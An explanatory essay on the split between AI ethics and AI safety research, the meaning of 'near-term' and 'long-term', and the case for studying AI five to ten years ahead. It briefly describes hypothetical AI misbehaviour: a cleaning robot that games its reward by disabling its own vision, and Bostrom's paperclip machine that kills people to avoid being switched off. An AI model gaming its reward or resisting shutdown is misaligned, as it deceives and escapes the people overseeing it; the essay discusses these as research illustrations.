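# Present-focused and long-term AI ethics, and the case for looking five to ten years ahead

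## Two research communities and their terms

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work on discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, mostly in systems that companies and governments already use. People in AI safety work on keeping highly capable systems under control and on preventing their catastrophic misuse or failure. Since about 2014 the two communities have disagreed, sometimes bitterly, over whether to focus first on current systems or on more capable future ones.

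The disagreement is older than either community. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced one side of it to 1965, when the early AI researcher I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. Several of the field's pioneers expected human-level machines soon. No such machines appeared, a quieter period (the "AI winter") followed, and most researchers turned to narrow programs for single jobs. Researchers became slightly embarrassed to discuss the far future. Baum cites the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who described colleagues' fears that work on advanced AI would "risk losing our respectability".

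### Basic terms

Almost all current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers feed a program many examples and the program adjusts itself to get better at a task. The resulting program is called a model. Until a few years ago a model usually did one job, such as finding faces in photographs or scoring loan applicants, but a general-purpose model can do many. For example, a large language model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and the same model can then draft a letter, translate it or write computer code. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A good score is evidence only of how well a model handles material that resembles those items.

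Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly human ability across a wide range of subjects and situations. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it. Superintelligence means a system far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild does not qualify.

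The present-focused and long-term views are opinions that people in either community may hold. The present-focused view is that attention should go first to existing AI systems and the harm they do now. The long-term view is that it should go first to much more capable future systems, or to very long-lasting effects. Most of AI ethics leans towards the present-focused view and much of AI safety towards the long-term view, but there are exceptions. A safety researcher can spend a career on robots that already work in factories, for example. The medium term is the period roughly five to ten years ahead, between today's systems and radically transformative ones. The everyday labels "near-term" and "long-term" are less precise than they sound, since each combines several distinctions.

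### How AI safety formed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises his argument that a superintelligent machine could turn out benevolent or catastrophic, and that because these outcomes are so far apart, research on steering it has to come before the machine is built. Good had raised a similar worry half a century earlier, but Bostrom's book reached a wider audience. Baum names it as the main cause of a "spike" in attention to long-term AI, and gives some of the credit to its sober tone and some to the celebrities who took up the subject. The timing also helped, because deep learning, the form of machine learning behind most recent advances, was starting to produce results in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and large predictions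 began to seem less far-fetched.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers from universities and companies together in Puerto Rico with people who shared Bostrom's worry. Much of the money for the work that followed came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a donation or a career can do the most good. Many of them argue that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of those than there are people alive today. They conclude that an event that could end civilisation or change its course matters more than almost anything else, even if it is unlikely.

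None of this told an engineer what to do on Monday morning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied a list of tasks. They wrote for mainstream machine-learning researchers and deliberately left superintelligence aside, because in their opinion one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. An accident, in their definition, happens when a designer has some objective in mind and the system that results does something harmful and unexpected. They followed a fictional office-cleaning robot through five versions of this:

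- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (negative side effects).
- The robot earns reward for an office free of mess, so it disables its own vision and finds none (reward hacking).
- The robot cannot ask the owner of every object on the floor whether it is rubbish, and has to act well on limited information (scalable oversight).
- The robot experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
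- The robot takes habits that were harmless in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The vase example illustrates how this community works. Penalising the robot for each kind of breakage fails, since nobody can list every kind in advance. Designers could instead penalise change in general, measured as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. The robot would then leave the vase alone, but it would also resist changes made by other people, because those would count against it too. Comparing the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still avoids penalising the robot for other people's changes, but standing still is a poor baseline for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how distance is measured, since a spinning fan can count as a constant environment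 under one measure and a constantly changing one under another.

Harm here means an outcome that the designer did not want, and the typical evidence is an argument or experiment showing that a given objective, competently pursued, leads to that outcome. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem. Later work relies heavily on benchmarks and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into misbehaving. Because no one has to be hurt first, researchers can study the failures of systems that do not exist yet, but they have no figures for how often the robot's accidents would happen or how many people they would hurt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five definitions with real cases and examined what the original categories had missed.

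### How AI ethics formed

AI ethics became a field with its own meetings through work on algorithms that make decisions about people. Starting in 2014, a small annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning discussed the effects of using algorithms to decide who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail rather than at home. Its founders had trouble at first persuading colleagues that there was anything to discuss. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, quotes one of them, Moritz Hardt, describing the common belief at the time that humans were biased and algorithms weren't.

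In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. That year the workshop sold out a hall at New York University's law school, and staff of the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission attended. Two academic conferences followed in 2018: AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and the one now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), which grew partly out of the workshop.

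*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), presented at the first FAccT, audited three commercial programs that label the face in a photograph as male or female. In two widely used benchmarks, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, so a program could fail on nearly all of them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they had many women in parliament and populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels on a standard six-point scale. Error rates on these portraits were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft,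 which made two of the programs, issued contrite statements.

A wrong gender label does limited damage on its own. Buolamwini and Gebru saw the serious harm arising when police or employers use face analysis as one step in a larger process, where an error can lead to a false accusation. Such accusations have since occurred. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for 11 hours on robbery and carjacking charges after a false match, when she was eight months pregnant. Her case supports the general warning, but it cannot confirm the audit's percentages because it involved a program that identifies individuals rather than one that classifies gender.

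Evidence in AI ethics usually starts with a product in use and a group it treats worse than others. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for a social system whose old inequalities the software encodes and spreads. Participants in the early workshops took a mathematical approach and debated definitions of fairness that a programmer could write as code. Later researchers asked who builds these systems, whom they work best for, and whether some should exist at all.

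Much of the money came from the companies under study. Google and Microsoft were the workshop's only corporate sponsors in 2016, and by 2019 DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter also sponsored the conference. Google also gave grants and hired many of the leading researchers. Simonite remarks that independent experts are sceptical of colleagues whom chemical or mining companies pay to study pollution, but that corporate researchers were central to this young field.

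The two communities also differ in what they value. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe safety research as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the interests of the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. They describe ethics research as egalitarian or as giving priority to the worst off. They warn that the names "safety" and "ethics" mislead. Biased policing is a matter of safety for the person under arrest, and concern for future generations is an ethical position. They also find that the communities agree on much, for instance that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously and that AI needs strong regulation. Even so, more than four in five collaborations are between authors from the same community, by Roytburg and Miller's count.

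### Gebru, Google and Hinton

Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team was part of Google Brain, the laboratory where Amodei and Olah had worked when they wrote about the cleaning robot. In 2020 Gebru wrote a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) lists its four main concerns: the energy and money used in training; collections of text too large to check for abusive content; research effort that might have gone into models that do well with smaller, more carefully chosen data sets, or into real understanding of language; and how easily fluent text fools people. The paper was partly a forecast, since ChatGPT was not released until two years later.

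That November, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google disclosed who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. If Google refused, she said, she would leave once her team could manage without her. She also wrote to an internal list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google maintains that she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" and that Google had been given only a day to review it. Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, citing violations of its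 code of conduct and security policies.

This quarrel between Google and its in-house critics did not involve AI safety at first. It became a grievance between the two communities in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about machines that might outsmart and manipulate people. A CNN interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he answered that "their concerns aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines that become more intelligent than people and take over.

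Many in AI ethics heard contempt in this. Mitchell was already upset that Hinton, then in a powerful position, had kept silent about Gebru's departure in 2020. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes her as saying, "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," referring to harms that included discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography. Hinton later told Rolling Stone that he still considered a takeover by digital intelligence the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He said he had not commented on Gebru's departure because colleagues he trusted held conflicting views of it.

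The reactions did not entirely follow community lines. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Prize with Hinton and largely shares his concerns, told O'Brien that both the short-term and long-term dangers were very serious. The Center for AI Safety is the non-profit organisation behind a 2023 statement on extinction risk. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers with fellowships there, wrote in The Boston Globe that "rhetoric like this should be avoided".

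### The question

Should people who study the harms of AI devote substantial effort to systems five to ten years away, and if so, why? The answer depends partly on whether anyone can know enough about those systems to prepare for them. Work on future AI has included both extrapolation, which projects a measured trend forward assuming its causes continue, and speculation, which concerns possible futures that no measured trend or known mechanism yet supports. The answer also depends on whether attention to future risks takes attention, money or regulation away from people whom AI harms now, as critics such as the researcher Kate Crawford have argued since 2016. Some hold that rapid gains in AI capability since then have made looking ahead necessary, but that claim also needs evidence.

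## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Most discussion of when AI's harms will occur uses the labels "near-term" and "long-term". These sometimes refer to dates, sometimes to kinds of AI system, and sometimes to the two sides of the dispute.

### Presentists and futurists

Baum's 2018 paper on the history of the dispute called the present-focused side presentists and the long-term side futurists. Presentists hold that "attention should go to existing and near-term AI", while futurists hold that it should go to "the potential for radically transformative long-term AI". Baum called the division a generalisation, since some AI experts accept both claims.

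Each label covers people with quite different motives. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence, the field's oldest ambition, and accept that their work may have little practical use for a long time. Others are ethically concerned about the far future and take up AI only because they believe it could change the course of civilisation. They compare transformative AI with nuclear war and global warming, and rarely with biased software. Presentists, in Baum's sense, are just as mixed. Many are engineers who want to work on systems they can test and who regard distant machines as outside normal science, and they may have no professional interest in harm. Others, like Kate Crawford, study discrimination.

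Baum noticed an irony in the ethical kind of futurism. The principle that all lives count equally leads people to oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing, but it also leads these futurists to set that bias aside in favour of the distant future. Their conclusion also depends on present bias having little effect on the distant future, which Baum presented only as a possibility.

### Four dimensions

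Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how other writers had defined the two labels and found that even a single author might define them by different standards. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. A problem that people face today and that better AI would make much worse fits both definitions.

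Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four choices that researchers make, each of them a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones. AI can improve in many ways before it comes anywhere near AGI, so there are many intermediate systems to consider.
- Impacts: whether to study AI's immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future. An effect may arrive next month, in eight years or in a century.
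- Certainty: whether to study effects that researchers understand well or more speculative ones. Between a measured error rate and a guess there are projections from trends and from known mechanisms, which deserve varying amounts of confidence.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones. Harms differ in how many people they reach and in how badly they hurt each person.

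The dimensions are related, since studying very large effects usually means tolerating more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated capabilities and impacts as things that "near" and "long" can mean, because both involve time. They treated certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a subject. The computer scientist Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The funder Open Philanthropy appealed to extremity when it expressed more interest in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply".

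Prunkl and Whittlestone also placed research groups on a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other. AI Now, an institute at New York University, was in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford mostly studied distant effects, but of systems at every level of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own research among the medium- and long-range effects of current and somewhat more capable systems. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes this area, which they thought others had neglected.

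A weakness of Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme is that its single dimension of impacts covers both when an issue arises and how long its consequences last. They had initially listed these as two of five things that people confuse. The two are different, since a harm that starts today can last a week or a century.

"Near-term" also misdescribes harm that has already happened, such as police holding Porcha Woodruff after a false face match. Bristow and colleagues add that bias and discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, so the label wrongly implies that they will end soon. It can also belittle people who care about these problems by suggesting that they are short-sighted. Bristow and colleagues think "long-term" flatters those who use it by implying that they see further. It may also be inaccurate, because failures to control AI could do significant harm within a decade.

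### Hard cases

Existential risks are among the harder things to classify. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The table places both on the four dimensions, along with three more ordinary cases. These placements are rough, and Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that positions on their own chart depended on questions nobody could yet answer well.

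| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased lending program that entrenches inequality | Current | Begin now and last for decades | High for the bias, low for the entrenchment | Moderate for each person, large in total |
| A weapon built with current AI | Current | Begin at first use and continue while the weapon is in service | High for some targeting errors, low for the effect on wars | From one wrongful death to mass casualties |
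| A far more capable future assistant that makes trivial mistakes | Much more advanced | Begin later and end quickly | Low | Small |
| Decisive existential risk | Much more advanced | Begin later and are permanent | Low | The highest possible |
| Accumulative existential risk | Current and moderately more advanced | Begin now and become permanent at the collapse | High for many of the separate harms, low for the collapse | Varied at each step, the highest possible at the end |

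The lending program is near-term by capability and, on some readings, long-term by impact. It could entrench inequality if it refuses loans to members of a group, they build up less wealth as a result, and the next program learns from records in which they look like worse risks. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes a broader version, in which algorithmic bias, job losses and the growing power of technology companies together lock in much more extreme global inequality. A commentator on Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, MichaelA (2020), in *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that such effects count as long-term. People who care most about the distant future take "very long-lasting" to mean centuries at least, and perhaps millions of years, and he saw no obvious way for today's biased software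 to matter for that long. He suspected that Prunkl and Whittlestone had in mind decades, or a century or two, which a legislature would consider long-term but a philosopher of human extinction would not. Even a claim that the effects will last for decades needs evidence that they persist, which an audit of present error rates cannot provide.

Weapons also complicate the distinction because old technology can stay in use in them for decades. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, pointed to the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s and which the United States plans to keep flying through the 2050s. He imagined engineers fitting it with current algorithms and leaving them in place for decades, much as some American nuclear weapon systems still used 1970s-era floppy disks in 2016. Baum also considered weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves, and judged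 that existing AI could not adequately tell enemy fighters from civilians but that medium-term AI might. Someone who objects to such weapons today because they would kill the wrong people therefore has a reason to follow the technology's development.

The table includes the future assistant with trivial faults because it is long-term by capability, but nobody would call it a long-term concern. In practice, "long-term concern" usually implies a catastrophe as well as an advanced machine.

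Most people in the dispute use "existential risk" to mean decisive existential risk. A standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off, and because human bodies contain material for more paperclips. The philosopher Toby Ord even defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes gradual accumulation.

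Kasirzadeh describes accumulation using systems analysis, the study of how parts of a connected system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, which build on the error and enlarge it. Near a threshold, even a modest shock can push the whole system past it. In a scenario set in 2040, criminals have hacked household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as authoritarian states, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society weakened in these ways might not survive a shock that a healthier one would absorb.

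If Kasirzadeh is right, several harms that AI ethicists study are also possible causes of existential risk. Hinton assumed the two were separate when he compared his own concerns with Gebru's. But the scenario is a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate its probability or say where the thresholds lie, and societies do recover from shocks. Still, it gives a reason to ask whether present harms compound, which research on each harm separately would not answer.

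### Etzioni, Bostrom and the 25-year horizon

An exchange in MIT Technology Review in 2016 shows how loose use of these terms can mislead. In September Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article denying that experts considered superintelligence a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the survey he used as evidence. That March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records in the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that these experts were not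 worried.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They explained that Russell had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years," but was worried all the same. Etzioni had not asked his respondents about danger, but Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom had also written that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close or its date to be predictable, and he thought the dates in his own surveys, if anything, gave too little weight to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify not thinking about climate change.

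Etzioni's figures were about when a capability would arrive, while Bostrom's case depended on how extreme the outcome could be and on the need to start work well in advance. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that their real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Other statements by Etzioni support that reading. According to the online magazine Inverse, he considered malevolent AI a legitimate concern for anyone looking 50 or 100 years ahead or more. In a later article, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises, he listed signs that AGI was approaching, among them fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Someone who trusts such signs can wait until they appear before starting work on the problem.

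Whether waiting is safe depends on how long superintelligence will take to arrive and how long it will take to make it safe. If it is 40 years away and making it safe takes 10, researchers can put the work off for 30 years, but if the work takes 50, they are already late. Etzioni's survey addressed only the arrival date. Dafoe and Russell said little about how long the safety work would take, noting only that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that it remained unsolved. Their reply shows that a distant date is not enough to dismiss a risk, but the date still matters to anyone deciding what to work on this year. Much of the exchange was about survey design and an insult to Bostrom that Etzioni had quoted, for which Etzioni apologised.

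### The medium term

Few people had studied the period between the near term and the long term. Parson, Re and colleagues, legal scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew attention to it early. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), they described a large cluster of research on applications already in use or about to arrive, a smaller one on existential risk, and "a wide gap" between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone specified a period when they called for research on what different parts of society might look like in five to ten years if current trends in AI continued. The University of Cambridge piece uses five to fifteen years, and there is no reason in the subject itself to favour either range.

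Parson and colleagues defined the middle range by the scale at which AI operates and the degree of human control over it, rather than by years. They observed that current AI products mostly fit into decisions that people and organisations already make, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a bank's loan. In the middle range, AI works at a much larger scale. It might take over so much of a familiar function that the people who used to decide lose their power, or it might bring under deliberate control something that no single person decides today, such as the outcome of a market. People still largely control what they build and use throughout this range, which ends when AI begins to direct itself. Baum (2020) found both boundaries debatable, because current AI arguably operates at a large scale already and a very advanced system would not necessarily escape human control.

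His own boundaries depend on the state of the technology. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are working on it with a clear path to deployment. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. The medium term is the period in between, and it could last a few years or many decades.

Definitions based on years and on technology can classify the same period differently. If developers built human-level AI in 2030, Baum's medium term would end then, and someone in 2026 planning ten years ahead would be planning for what Baum calls the long term. A range given in years also depends on its starting date. Five to ten years from February 2020, when Prunkl and Whittlestone published their paper, meant 2025 to 2030, and part of that period has already passed.

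Baum hoped that the interval would interest both sides. His medium-term AI hypothesis is that some period between now and human-level AI matters by both presentist and futurist standards. The alternative is a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. Whether the hypothesis is right depends largely on continuity, meaning how much of today's technology and its social setting survives until human-level AI arrives. He found the best support for it in institutions. The United Nations dates from 1945, and the same five countries still hold the permanent seats on its Security Council, so a body that governments set up for current AI might outlast several generations of the technology. His evidence on cooperation among AI developers was inconclusive. He inferred each side's interests from its principles and did not survey presentists or futurists, so the hypothesis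 remained untested as a claim about real people's interests.

The interval is also hard to study. Parson (2020), in a later paper also called *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, explained why. Researchers can observe immediate effects. At the far extreme, theorists can stipulate what a superintelligent machine is like, assume its powers would outweigh social and political conditions, and deduce what follows. Effects in between can't be observed yet, and social and political conditions still influence them. Parson proposed studying the people and organisations that make decisions about AI, their interests, and what they know.

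### Facts and values

The choice between focusing on the present and focusing on the future depends partly on empirical questions that people disagree about. The main one is how fast AI will progress. Preparing for advanced systems is urgent if capabilities will rise quickly or in sudden jumps, but if they will rise slowly, there is time to deal with today's problems first. People also disagree about how severe particular harms are and whether research done now can reduce future ones. According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the root differences between the two communities is their view of how likely uncontrollable AI is.

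Other disagreements are normative. They concern what people ought to value, so measuring AI progress cannot settle them. For example, someone may believe that we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live later, or that we should help the worst-off first.

One kind is easy to mistake for the other because people can have the same priority for different reasons. Of three researchers who study biased lending, one may feel a special duty to people alive today, another may think advanced AI is too distant or unpredictable to study, and a third may believe present injustice is as serious as anything to come. Proof of rapid progress in AI would directly undermine only the belief that advanced AI is distant.

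Values alone do not settle the matter either. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that someone who prioritizes the worst-off would probably work on fairness and social justice. MichaelA replied that the same principle could lead to work on existential risk. For instance, a person might believe that future people count fully and that death is worse than the injustices that work on fairness would relieve. Some existential-risk research might also prevent a lasting tyranny, whose subjects could be the worst-off people in history.

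Facts also affect how much a difference in values matters. If the earliest plausible catastrophe were two centuries away, whether to act on it now would depend almost entirely on what we owe to people not yet born. If it could come within ten years, most of its victims would already be alive, and someone who cares only about the living would have reason to try to prevent it.

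## The argument for looking five to ten years ahead

Writers who want more work on AI's medium term rarely set out their reasoning in full. Pieced together from several of them, the argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities change substantially within the time that institutions need to respond.
2. Some early choices about a technology are hard to reverse.
3. The worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before it deserves attention.
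4. Researchers can say something useful about the next five to ten years.

The conclusion is that people who study the harms of AI should spend substantial effort now on the period five to ten years ahead. The premises support this conclusion only when taken together. Institutions could wait for harm to appear if they could respond at once or undo any mistake. And if nobody could say anything useful about the period, the effort would be wasted however much was at stake.

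### Premise 1: capabilities change faster than institutions respond

The International AI Safety Report is a research review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that AI agents, programs that act with little human supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The yearly schedule had already proved too slow, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an extra update between editions.

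Laws take longer than reviews. The European Commission, which drafts European Union legislation, proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. It said it would address the challenges of AI "in a future-proof manner" (European Commission, 2021), and it opened the proposal's explanatory memorandum by calling AI a "fast evolving family of technologies" (reproduced in EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206*, 2021).

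Even so, they organised the rules around uses. The aim, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, was to address the risks of using AI "in certain contexts". For example, a program that screens job applicants would carry strict duties, while a spam filter would carry hardly any. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single intended use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, and the Act that entered into force in 2024 has separate duties for the providers of general-purpose models. Governments were already revising the text a year before ChatGPT's release, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), so ChatGPT was not the only reason it changed.

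The table gives the main dates. Most come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the last two come from its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
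| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 87 |

For a year, providers of the most advanced models had to assess and reduce the risks of those models, but the Commission could not enforce this duty. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to adapt them, according to Stieffatre in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The rules for high-risk uses,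 the core of the 2021 proposal, will take effect last.

One measure of how much AI can change in 63 months is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, which is close to the long-run rate measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, it doubles nine times in 63 months and grows 512-fold. If AI systems could manage one-minute tasks when the Commission made its proposal, they would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours by the time the Commission could fine anyone. Even if the time horizon doubled only every twelve months, it would grow about 38-fold.

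A 512-fold increase in the length of tasks does not imply a 512-fold increase in harm. Lawmakers can also revise rules, as they did here. They added the general-purpose duties before the Act took effect, and in 2026 a further law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual material. An earlier rule would not necessarily have been better. Anyone writing detailed duties for general-purpose models in early 2021 would have had only the language models of that time as a guide, and might have regulated the wrong features. Organising rules by use also has merits. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, agreed that AI in critical infrastructure needs extra care, but judged the approach insufficient for understanding every AI risk. The timetable shows that a law can fall behind the technology it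 regulates before anyone can enforce it, but it is weaker evidence that forecasting would have prevented this.

The best objection to the premise is that governments can move very fast when they have to. In September 2026, Bengio compared the current moment in AI with Covid-19, according to DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a report in The Guardian. He recalled that governments took unprecedented measures in 2020 once they understood what was at stake, and saw this as grounds for optimism that they might soon do the same for AI. But if governments can act in weeks, a slow European timetable is weak evidence of how they would behave in an emergency.

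The reply is that a fast emergency response helps only if the emergency becomes visible in time. The same article describes a letter in which 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, warned that once the public can see the size of the problem, it may be too late to intervene. In 2020, governments could also draw on decades of epidemiology and existing public-health law. In an AI emergency, they would have much less to draw on unless someone had prepared it beforehand.

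Another doubt is that a rapid rise in test results may overstate how fast institutions have to respond. Bengio and colleagues report that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. However, people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and at least 700 million use the leading systems every week. Adoption exceeds half the population in some countries and is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the need to respond is more urgent for some governments than for others.

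### Premise 2: some early choices are hard to reverse

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the control dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are known, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were rare, a city could have laid out its streets differently at little cost, but few people could have explained why it should. By the time the reasons were clear, homes, shops and jobs depended on the roads.

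Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, applied a related idea to the dispute between the two communities. Technology can be path-dependent, meaning that decisions made now limit later options. They argued that research directions, policies and collaborations formed around current problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people who care about the distant future have reason to follow present-day work. People who work on current problems could in turn use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency plans. The argument leaves open which of today's choices will matter.

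Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a decision that can't be reversed. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, that users can more easily remove its safeguards, and that they can run it where nobody monitors them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can quickly withdraw it. Open-weight models are also very useful, especially to researchers and firms without much money, so publishing one may still be justified, but the developer has to consider what people might do with it several years later, when better tools are available.

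A critic can reply that rules are path-dependent too, so irreversibility is as good a reason for delaying regulation as for hurrying it. A law becomes harder to repeal once agencies and compliance departments have been created and companies have adjusted to it. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early can entrench ineffective interventions.

The reply is to compare how hard each choice would be to undo. A legislature can give a law an expiry date, and a developer can release a model to a few users before making it public. Collingridge, who was pessimistic about predicting a technology's effects, recommended keeping decisions easy to correct in this way. His advice reduces the need for accurate forecasts, but somebody still has to think about the years ahead to work out which choices will soon become hard to correct.

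### Premise 3: worse outcomes deserve attention at lower probabilities

The philosopher Huw Price wanted a slogan for this principle as memorable as "correlation is not causation". He made it the title of *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), his answer to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe. The slogan means that the bigger the possible bang, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

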